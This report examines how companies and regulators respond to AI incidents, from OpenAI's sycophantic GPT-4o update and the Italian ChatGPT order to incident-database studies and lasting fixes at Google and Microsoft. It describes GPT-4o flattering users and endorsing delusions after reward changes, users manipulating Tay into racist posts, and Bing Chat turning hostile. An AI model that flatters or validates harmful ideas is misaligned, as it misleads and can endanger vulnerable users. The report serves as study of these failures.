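An organization can reverse its response to public criticism within hours. The US National Eating Disorders Association ran a chatbot called Tessa, and a user posted on Instagram that it had given her harmful advice. The association's vice president of communications accused her of lying. After other users expressed outrage, the executive deleted the comment and retracted the accusation. The association later abandoned Tessa.

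Public pressure worked better than private contact. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked less well for people with darker skin, and the company did not respond to complaints until one tweet went viral. It then invited the tweet's author to a call, which reassured him, but nobody else learned what Zoom had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that when a case was settled privately in this way, the company was much less likely to fix or abandon the product.

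Press and political pressure also reinforce each other. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment. Right after an Associated Press story, Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about racial bias in the tool, and the department decided to stop using it within two weeks of the story.

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected the outcome or its timing. Owners dropped consumer products faster than systems that officials used on people who often did not know about them. Stand-alone products, such as chatbots, were easier to give up than systems on which other processes depended. For example, when courts struck down tools for allocating home care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people. Early public notice, outside access for audits, visible criticism and receptive lawmakers all helped the critics.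 The last factor was the owner's purpose. A landlord who uses software to raise rents has little reason to drop it when critics object that it raises rents.

Owners gave up most of the 24 systems by choice. When courts or government agencies forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over cuts to home care. Part of the difference in time probably comes from which disputes reach court, since an owner who gives in early does not need to be sued.

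Most of these factors suggest that a company with a public chatbot will respond quickly. Anyone can test the product, criticism spreads easily, and the company can switch off a feature without the reorganization a welfare office might need. However, Johnson and colleagues caution that their account may not fit recent generative AI. AI companies facing criticism have also mostly repaired their products rather than abandoned them.

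### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in a way that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them even when they were angry, deluded or about to do something rash. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

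An invented example shows how a new signal can change which answer training favors. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, and it still scores higher overall, by 0.70 to about 0.68, if approval counts for 25% of the total. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training begins to favor flattery. OpenAI's real signals are more complicated, but the company similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

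The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated test results were generally good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives an update to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

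The only warning came from expert testers who talk with each new model, some of whom reported that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over their impressions and launched the update. A week after the full release, it described this as the wrong decision.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI needed a way to check that the model followed this principle, not a new principle.

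Users noticed within days. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and concern among AI experts and former executives. The table shows OpenAI's response, with time counted from April 25, when it finished releasing the update.

| Date | OpenAI's response | Days after full release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 27, 2025 | Changed the system prompt | 2 |
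| April 28 | Began returning to the previous version | 3 |
| April 29 | Published a first statement | 4 |
| May 2 | Explained the failure and promised new checks | 7 |
| August 7 | Released retrained models and published a sycophancy score | 104 |

OpenAI took all three fast steps within four days, but in the reverse of the usual order, starting with the narrow block and ending with the statement. The rollback took about 24 hours once OpenAI had decided on it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training, which took more than three months to reach the public in a new model.

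On May 2, OpenAI made broader promises. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process (the fifth step) and treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good (the sixth). It would also give more weight to the testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

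#### The test appears, and the old model returns

The GPT-5 System Card, published in August, included the sycophancy test. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

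This is good evidence of a real improvement, because the baseline was GPT-4o after the rollback, not the faulty update. But OpenAI designed the test and trained the model on a similar score, so some of the improvement may be specific to what its grading system labels as sycophancy.

After many users protested against the less flattering GPT-5, OpenAI soon restored the withdrawn GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In its notice of GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company said this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

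Users thus both encouraged and opposed sycophancy, so a company that simply follows its users has no stable rule on flattery. User approval was part of the training signal that produced the sycophancy, and user complaints then exposed the problem. Three months later, other users, or perhaps some of the same ones, demanded a model known for sycophancy.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on February 13, 2026. It said that its later models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share was higher among people who could use the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. OpenAI did not mention sycophancy in its notice. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the center of several lawsuits over self-harm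 and delusions.

#### The promises in 2026

Several later OpenAI system cards no longer have a separate section for the sycophancy test. It is missing from the tables of contents of *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April; *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July; and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT. OpenAI may still run the test internally or count sycophancy under another heading.

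All three cards report scores for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, based on long conversations with simulated users. This is some progress, since in May 2025 OpenAI's researchers were working on emotional reliance but their work was not yet part of its release process. The August card also fits the promise to explain smaller updates, since it covers new versions of models that were only a month old.

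The scores are hard to compare over time. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a mental health score of 0.981, meaning that 98.1% of its replies in the test complied with policy. In July, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.820 on a test with the same name. OpenAI explained that comparison scores come from recent snapshots of each model and may vary slightly, but a drop of 0.161 is larger than a slight variation.

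The promise to block launches was tested in August 2026, when the share of acceptable replies in the self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for one of the new ones, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still released the model, having seen no increase in bad replies in experiments with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results disagreed.

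The situation resembles April 2025, when favorable results from real use also outweighed a warning from another kind of check. But the 2026 experiment looked for harmful replies, which is much closer to what OpenAI needed to know than the 2025 experiment's measure of whether people liked the model. The self-harm test is also deliberately difficult, so its failure rate does not apply to ordinary conversations. The decision may have been right, but it suggests that OpenAI weighs a bad score against other evidence rather than treating it as an automatic stop.

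### The Italian order against ChatGPT

In 2023, a regulator set conditions for OpenAI. On March 20, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the payment information of about 1.2% of subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante mentioned the leak, but most of its objections concerned ChatGPT's normal operation. OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, and the authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the models. ChatGPT also gave out false information about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

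On April 11, the authority listed what OpenAI had to do to resume service, mostly by the end of the month. The company had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and base its training on consent or "legitimate interest", two of the legal grounds that European privacy law allows. It had to let people object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or deleted. It also had to ask users' ages when the service reopened, introduce age verification by September 30, and run a public information campaign.

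ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, about four weeks after the block. OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, added a form that let Europeans keep their data out of training, and put up a page asking Italian users to confirm their age. It also offered to delete false statements about people, because it considered correcting them technically impossible at the time.

Even under a legal order, OpenAI made the easiest changes first. It could add a notice, a form and an age question without retraining a model. The authority also objected to the collection of personal data for training, which was central to OpenAI's business, but the company mainly had to name a different legal ground and let people opt out. The authority kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company challenged in court.

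The order was still much faster than the court cases that Johnson and colleagues studied. The authority could impose a temporary stop before it had finished investigating, so OpenAI was losing Italian users while the two sides negotiated. The authority's written conditions also gave outsiders a dated list to check the company's actions against. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI wrote its own list, and nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it.

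### Why companies choose fixes they already have

In both cases, OpenAI acted fastest where it had something ready. The previous version of GPT-4o was available, so OpenAI could replace the faulty one in a day. But its release process had no sycophancy test, and it took months to publish a score. Kingdon saw the same thing in Congress, where the proposal that passes after a disaster is often an old one.

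An existing fix is easier to adopt in a crisis because someone has already worked out what it costs and what it might break, and probably has colleagues who support it. Managers under pressure can approve it without first agreeing on what caused the incident. British exam boards were in a similar position in 2020, when students protested against grades that an algorithm had assigned. Teachers had already assessed the students, so the boards could replace the algorithm's grades with the teachers' assessments.

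The disadvantage is that a ready-made fix may address a different problem, because staff designed it for concerns they had before the incident. It can easily become a cosmetic restriction, which stops the publicized behavior or answers the criticism but leaves the cause in place. The lesson for people who want safer products is to do the preparatory work between incidents. If OpenAI had turned its staff's discussions of sycophancy into a test before April 2025, the testers would have had test results to support their doubts.

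### Would the change have happened anyway?

If a company adopts a fix it already had, it may have been about to do so anyway. On April 25, 2023, while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which also kept those conversations out of training. This looked like a response to the Italian order, but Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that it came from months of earlier work. Both accounts could be partly true, since an order can speed up a project already under way.

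Companies may also want credit for responding. When journalists noticed Bard's error in February 2023, Google replied that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing and pointed to its trusted tester program, which it had announced two days before the error made news.

Johnson and colleagues had the same difficulty. Few owners explained publicly why they had abandoned an algorithm, and those who did often cited its harms. The researchers suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts also influenced some of these decisions.

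Roadmaps, engineering tickets and test plans dated before the incident are the most direct evidence, because they would show whether the change was already scheduled, and for when. The retirement of GPT-4o is a rare case where the earlier plan was public. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025 and finally retired it in February 2026, so the users' protest delayed its retirement by about six months. OpenAI's reason for choosing February is harder to determine, because low usage, better replacements and the lawsuits were all reasons to retire it.

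A close match between the change and the fault is also evidence that the incident caused the change. The incident clearly caused the April 2025 rollback, because companies don't plan to withdraw an update three days after releasing it. A general promise of better testing is much weaker evidence, because a company could make it at any time.

An outsider who credits an incident with whatever update follows it will sometimes be wrong, because companies also update their models routinely. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, there is about a one in five chance that an update will arrive in the two weeks after any given date. The more frequent the updates, the more often the outsider will be wrong.

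Another method is to compare a company that had a publicized incident with similar companies that did not. If they all make the same change in the same month, the reason may be a new law or a shared technical advance. The comparison is imperfect because competitors may also be reacting to the incident.

Sometimes even a company's own account does not show why its rules changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. Those tests can block staff from using the model. OpenAI had tightened its controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterward, it concluded that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it tightened them again. The card does not separate the effect of the incident from that of the model's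 growing abilities. To do that, researchers would need drafts and meeting notes from before the incident, or interviews with the people who made the decision. Companies seldom hand over such records voluntarily, but a court can order them to.

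## What do incident databases show about company responses?

OpenAI described its response to the GPT-4o failure in unusual detail, but one case cannot show how often companies respond that way. Three research teams have used incident databases, which are public collections of AI incidents drawn mostly from news reports, to tally what happened after hundreds or thousands of incidents. Their results suggest that companies comment on incidents far more often than they visibly change anything. The databases provide much weaker evidence about what companies change in private or whether a change worked.

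### The three main databases

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, modeling it on the shared accident records that helped make flying safe. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editors record allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on every factual claim. Anyone can submit a news report, and the editors review it before adding it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent in hundreds. The most active submitters were current or former editors.

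Volunteers around the world maintain the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. It has a wider scope than the AI Incident Database (AIID), also covering ordinary algorithms and disputes over systems that may not have hurt anyone yet. An entry usually has a summary, some analysis of the causes and links to news coverage.

The OECD monitor uses software to scan news from around the world and write the entries. It counts both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. In November 2026 its hazards included Norway's limits on new data centers, which the government imposed to avoid electricity shortages, and a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Neither case involved a failure of a company's AI system, so no company had anything to fix.

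| Database | What it counts | Who enters the cases | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Members of the public and editors | 362 incidents in 2025; entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Volunteers | 1,478 entries in the data that Popchanovska and colleagues used in 2026 |
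| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software | About 18,935 entries in November 2026 |

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate of harm

The AIID counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index. The trade outlet AI News, reporting on the Index, put the count at under 100 a year before 2022. It also reported that the OECD monitor's entries peaked at 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average, the monitor would add about 3,900 entries a year, more than ten times the AIID's total for 2025. The reported number of AI incidents therefore depends heavily on who is counting and what they include.

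These totals don't account for how much people use AI. If AI use doubled between 2024 and 2025, incidents per use fell by about a fifth, despite the 55% rise in total incidents. If use grew by only 20%, incidents per use rose by about 30%.

The AIID's total also depends on what its editors decide to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added from May through July 2026, 15 of which concern Kosovo. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, Atherton searched local news for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

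More than 40 of the 148 new entries describe events from before 2026, including one from January 2020. The roundup for August to October 2025 began at entry 1153 (Atherton, 2025), so the editors added 466 entries in the twelve months to July 2026. Some of the increase over the 362 incidents of 2025 comes from the editors adding older incidents. They also revise the totals for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

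The OECD tries to correct for growth by dividing the number of incidents in its monitor by the number of AI-related events in the news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, reported that incidents were rising but that this share was stable. The monitor's website now describes the share as falling. Neither trend shows that AI is getting safer per use, because the share falls if journalists write more about AI companies' earnings and new data centers, even if people suffer as much harm as before.

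The mix of incidents in a database matters as much as the total when studying company responses. The largest groups in Atherton's 2026 list are scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. Victims and journalists often cannot tell which company's software an anonymous scammer used, so no company comes under pressure to respond. If such cases became more common, the share of incidents with a company response would fall even if companies behaved as before.

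### How often companies make a visible change

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined all 1,060 complete entries in the AIAAIC repository from before December 2024. They listed ten actions that can follow an incident, based on 200 cases in which someone had responded substantially. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to identify which of these actions each entry's summary and linked articles explicitly mentioned, and who had taken them.

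The table shows seven of the ten actions. "Companies" means firms that developed, used or sold the system that caused the harm, so it includes both an airline that uses a faulty chatbot and the chatbot's maker.

| Reported action | Incidents, action by anyone | Incidents, action by companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement by the responsible party | 541 (51.0%) | 489 (46.1%) |
| Investigation | 357 (33.7%) | 72 (6.8%) |
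| Removal of content or product recall | 121 (11.4%) | 97 (9.2%) |
| Change to the system's design | 112 (10.6%) | 109 (10.3%) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 (7.5%) | 29 (2.7%) |
| Compensation | 65 (6.1%) | 53 (5.0%) |
| End of a product or feature | 47 (4.4%) | 39 (3.7%) |

Companies responded to more than four times as many incidents with a statement as with a design change. The statement category includes denials and excuses as well as admissions. After a crash, for example, Tesla published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

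Changes in company policy were rarer still, with only 29 cases. They range from restrictions on how a product can be used to changes in documents. After a defamatory video, Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos, let only verified business customers create content and banned topics such as politics and race. TikTok added a Dutch version of its privacy policy after the Dutch data protection authority fined it €750,000 for not having one.

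#### The 28% figure for reform

Xiao and colleagues group the ten actions under four goals and report some form of "reform" in 28% of incidents. This figure must include content removals and product recalls, because the other reform actions would cover only 238 incidents, or 22.5%, even if none overlapped. Those actions are 112 design changes, 47 discontinued products or features, and 79 changes of law or policy.

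The paper is inconsistent about whether removals and recalls count as "reform" or "remedy". Its summary table lists them under reform, but the text discusses them under remedy and describes them as reactive steps that leave design flaws in place. The discussion section gives a figure of 22% for structural changes but still mentions recalls among them.

The 28% includes roughly 60 incidents counted as reform where the only reported change was a removal or recall, so it may overstate how often an incident leads to a deeper change. Some of these may have been real repairs, since a recall can fix a dangerous feature in thousands of cars, but taking down one harmful image is closer to a cosmetic restriction.

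The 28% also includes new laws, which governments made. If we count only company actions and leave out removals and recalls, companies visibly reformed something after between 10.3% and 16.7% of incidents. The lower figure is right if every company that ended a product or changed a policy also changed a design, and the higher one is right if none did.

#### How reliable are the labels?

To check the model, three people labeled 200 entries, 20 for each action. The model's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on whether an action had occurred and 79% of the time on who had taken it. For design changes, the model was right in 16 of 20 entries.

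That is decent accuracy, but the counts of rarer actions could still be far off. Half of the test entries contained the action being tested, while only about a tenth of the full set has a design change. If the model wrongly labeled 5% of the entries without a design change as having one, about 50 of the 112 cases would be false. It may also have missed real design changes, which would make the true number higher. The large gap between statements and changes would probably survive such errors, but the percentages are less certain than their decimal places imply.

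The researchers' own reading was also less bleak than the model's counts. They judged that 671 of the 1,060 incidents (63%) had led to something more tangible than words. But that figure includes investigations with consequences, and regulators carried out most of the investigations in the data, so the results often came about because someone outside the company acted.

### Why studies of the same database disagree

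Popchanovska and colleagues found a reported response in 1,136 of the AIID's 1,200 entries (95%), while Richards and colleagues found that its editors had tagged responses in 48 of 962 incidents (5%). The results differ almost entirely because the two teams counted different things as responses.

Richards and colleagues relied on response tags that the AIID's editors began adding in 2023. The editors wanted official public responses from the companies allegedly responsible, hoping these would supply technical details that news reports lack, as software makers do when they disclose security flaws. Incidents from earlier years were less likely to get a tag, so the 5% is not a true response rate.

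Popchanovska and colleagues counted any action that anyone took after an incident. They combined the AIID with AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, for 9,705 entries, and used the first news article linked to each entry. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini listed all such actions reported in the article. It found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost nine more. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five of 32 labels.

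The response looks strong in those 6,893 entries. Courts, regulators or police acted in 33.5% to 44.6% of them, depending on the database. Someone restricted an AI system or its use in 19.5% to 25.2%, and only 3.3% to 4.4% included an explicit denial of responsibility or refusal to act.

Part of the explanation is that the percentages leave out entries without a response. With those included, restrictions appear in roughly 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries. That may be slightly too low, because some of the excluded articles did not describe an AI incident. Xiao and colleagues found a similar range. In their data, somebody removed content or recalled or ended a product in 11% to 16% of incidents, depending on how much these actions overlap. The match is only rough because the two studies used different categories and partly different cases, but it suggests that they differ more in how they calculated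 percentages than in how often they found these responses.

Popchanovska and colleagues also did not separate companies' actions from other people's. They describe five records about lawyers who cited court cases invented by ChatGPT or other AI tools. All five have a label for legal action because judges fined or otherwise punished the lawyers. None includes a report of an AI company restricting its product. Someone who read only the labels would not know that the responses came from judges rather than the makers of the AI systems.

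Finally, they defined action broadly. A promise counts the same as a completed change, and general advice to the public can add to an entry's labels. The items taken from an article about online fraud included a tip to check the addresses of messages and websites. In another case, an executive replied "I heard your protest, thank you" to an engineer who had interrupted an event, and the model labeled the record as a denial.

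The model applied these broad categories fairly consistently. Two people labeled 300 of the records without seeing its choices. The researchers measured agreement between two sets of labels by dividing the number they shared by the number that appeared in either, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. However, the people and the model all worked from the names of the categories, without the detailed definitions, so the scores show that they understood the names in similar ways but don't show whether the labels fit the definitions. To check the extracted statements, the researchers had a different AI model compare 375 of them with the original articles, and it judged 87% faithful.

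The small number of records labeled as denials (288, or 3% of all entries) is probably the least reliable result. A company that refuses to comment or waits for the story to pass seldom gives a journalist anything to write about, so such avoidance rarely appears in the data. Popchanovska and colleagues consider their figure an underestimate.

### Why companies volunteer so little

Companies rarely explained their own failures in the reports tagged as responses that Richards and colleagues studied. The 48 incidents had 163 such reports, and 97% of them did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but only 163 fits the percentage.) Many reports covered other people's reactions. For example, 21 of them follow how parents, the school, the police and legislators reacted when fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey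 high school.

In other reports, the only company response was a quotation obtained by a journalist or regulator, often blaming somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The maker of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, pointed out that hospitals could adjust the tool themselves.

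Only five reports were official responses. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its 2016 launch. Another came from the operator of a security robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. In a third, Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. In each case, the failure was too public to deny. The companies promised to learn from it but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. As far as Richards and colleagues could tell, no company had submitted a response directly to the database.

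AIID incidents are not more likely to have a tagged response when the responsible company is known. One organization both built and ran the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents in which nobody knows who built or used the system make up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with responses. Most of the tagged reports in these cases are about victims and politicians who demanded new laws because they had no company to turn to, so the figures do not show that anonymity makes companies more responsive.

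Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies take complaints from other organizations more seriously than complaints from users. Microsoft responded to the outcry over Tay with a blog post, but years later, when its technology harmed an organization, it opened an investigation within a month. The researchers call this pattern tentative, and two incidents at one company are very weak evidence for it.

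The risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to stay quiet about their products' failures, even though they understand those failures best. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the AIID's founder, explains that a written account of how a product hurt someone can become evidence against the company. It cites a March 2026 case in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

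McGregor adds that many companies collect similar information under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. An engineer can fix a bug without anyone calling it an incident. If this is common, the databases miss much of how companies learn, which is one argument for mandatory reporting.

### What news reports leave out

An entry in any of these databases requires at least one news report. Journalists tend to cover surprising or controversial events, and only a small fraction of their stories reach the AIID, mostly from English-language media. A harm that happens in private, or in a country whose news the editors do not follow, is unlikely to appear. The recorded cases therefore differ systematically from the unrecorded ones, a problem researchers call sampling bias.

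The bias affects responses as well as incidents. Lawsuits, fines and public orders leave documents that journalists can find, but retraining a model or adjusting a filter usually doesn't, so the databases probably overrepresent legal actions and underrepresent technical fixes. OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o's system prompt, for example, is on record because the company chose to describe it.

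Surveys can capture some of the incidents that never make the news. AI News reports that in a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. Over the same period, the share rating their own incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. These are self-assessments, and managers may have become stricter judges. But the results suggest that incidents inside organizations are common, and that many managers are not satisfied with how their organizations respond.

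Database entries also tend to end when news coverage does. This especially limits the study by Popchanovska and colleagues, which used only the first article linked to each entry. OpenAI published its sycophancy score more than three months after the faulty GPT-4o update, so no article from the week of the incident could have mentioned it. The study's method therefore misses most slow steps, though it picks up fast ones such as statements and rollbacks.

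Later coverage can also reverse an incident's apparent outcome. In January 2023, the technology site CNET was criticized for AI-written articles that contained errors and copied other publishers' phrasing. One database record, based on an article from the time, reports that CNET's parent company paused AI-generated articles. A record in another database is based on a later article, which reported that CNET was preparing to use the tool again in February. A researcher who read only the first record would conclude that the company had stopped, when the pause had lasted a few weeks. Neither record was labeled as a restriction, so the study's totals omit the pause.

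A record can also wrongly list another company's response. ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having murdered two of his sons, and the record of that incident is labeled as a restriction. But the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its AI news summaries in Britain. Popchanovska and colleagues found this mistake by checking the case by hand, which they could do for only a few of their thousands of records.

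Companies' promises are also hard to check. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about bereavement fares, the airline said it would update the chatbot. A tribunal later issued a binding order for the airline to pay him about C$812, and the airline said it would comply. The databases record the promise and the payment, but not whether the chatbot improved.

The databases miss changes that companies make without announcing them, and they count promised changes that companies never make. Publicized incidents probably also put more pressure on companies than other incidents do, so even accurate figures for them would likely be too high for AI failures in general. Nobody knows how large these effects are, and there is no good reason to assume that they cancel out. The figures are best read as the share of reported incidents with a reported response.

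### Does more coverage bring more change?

The most useful study would compare how companies responded to similar incidents that received heavy and light coverage. If companies fixed only the heavily covered failures, that would be good evidence that publicity changes their behavior. None of these three studies makes that comparison. Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry, which removed differences in coverage, and Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much attention each incident received.

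The AIID holds between one and 58 reports on each incident, but this number is an unreliable measure of news coverage because it depends partly on how long one person keeps searching. Richards and colleagues decided against using it. They found that one person often submits most of the reports on an incident, and a frequent submitter told them about stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. A separate news archive would provide a better measure.

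Every incident in the databases has had some coverage, so even a good measure of coverage could not show how companies respond to incidents that get none. The private complaints that Johnson and colleagues described, such as those Zoom ignored until a tweet went viral, come closer to showing this, but they are individual cases.

Researchers would also have to follow the same fault over time to know whether a response worked. Popchanovska and colleagues leave this to future work, and suggest comparing types of response by whether similar incidents recur, how long the harm lasts and how quickly people recover.

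The databases show that some failures keep happening. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The fine was widely publicized, yet the AIID's additions from May through July 2026 include at least nine court cases with AI-related errors in citations, quotations or other legal material. Penalties for lawyers have not ended the problem, but they may have reduced the share of AI-assisted filings that contain errors. The databases can't settle this, because far more lawyers now use AI and no database counts the filings without errors.

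Similar failures can also occur at different companies. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it did not detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from a competitor, Coco, crashed into a bus shelter in the same city. That was too soon to expect Coco to have learned from the first crash. A third crash a year later would be more informative if researchers knew how many miles the robots had driven in the meantime and whether either company had changed its sensors or software.

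## Do the changes last?

To find out whether a change has lasted, someone has to go back to the same product long after the news coverage has ended. Reporters and researchers have done this for several well-known failures at Google, Microsoft and xAI. Three tests help to tell a lasting improvement from a cosmetic restriction:

1. The change is still in force a year later. By then attention has usually passed, as it had after the first Tesla and Uber deaths.
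2. It addresses the cause. A filter can stay in place for years while the fault behind it remains.
3. Independent testing finds less of the harm. A company can train a model to do well on the company's own test, which is one reason for some caution about OpenAI's sycophancy score.

### Google Photos

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, labeled pictures automatically so that users could search for a dog or a beach. That summer, a software developer named Jacky Alciné found that it had labeled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized, stopped the app from using the label at all, and promised to fix the problem.

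WIRED tested the app in 2018. According to its article, archived in the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" after the incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". In WIRED's tests, a search for "African american" found only a picture of grazing antelope, and "black man" brought up black-and-white photos of men of any race.

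The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the block was still in place five years later. In a test collection of 44 images, Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The only primates it recognized were lemurs. This result may not describe the app today, because Google has since built a new search for it around its Gemini model. In March 2026, Google promised a simple switch back to the classic version, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

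The block passes the first test because it has lasted at least eight years. It fails the second because removing a label doesn't fix either of the problems that two former employees described to The New York Times. They said Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people, and had missed the fault because too few employees tried the feature before release. Google says it has since diversified its image data, but users can't judge the result while the feature is off. One attempt to collect better data went wrong in 2019, when contractors gathering face scans for a different Google product reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

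The third test gives an odd result: the app no longer labels people as gorillas because it never uses the word. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended the block, arguing that people seldom need to label a gorilla and that a mistake would repeat a racist insult.

This probably also explains why the block lasted so long. A company can legally reverse its own rule, but almost nobody gains from reversing this one, and a single new error would revive the scandal.

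Another Google product, the Nest home-security camera, provides better evidence of learning. It mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, and the company fixed the problem before customers could use the feature. In 2015, Google had found out about a similar fault from a customer.

### Microsoft's Tay and Bing Chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, on March 23, 2016, and took it offline about 16 hours later because users had gotten it to post racist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. A week later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online, then took it down permanently after it posted more inappropriate messages.

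The withdrawal lasted, but in December 2016 Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, which refused to discuss politics or religion. Zo still told a BuzzFeed News reporter in 2017 that the Quran was very violent. The refusals also did some harm. Quartz reported in 2018 that Zo sympathized with a user who wrote about being bullied, but turned the same user away when the message mentioned being Muslim. As with the gorilla label, a crude block on a word mainly affected the group it was supposed to protect.

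Microsoft's next famous failure came in February 2023, when it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users. In long conversations, the chatbot could become hostile or strangely emotional. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, so the cap had little effect on most of them.

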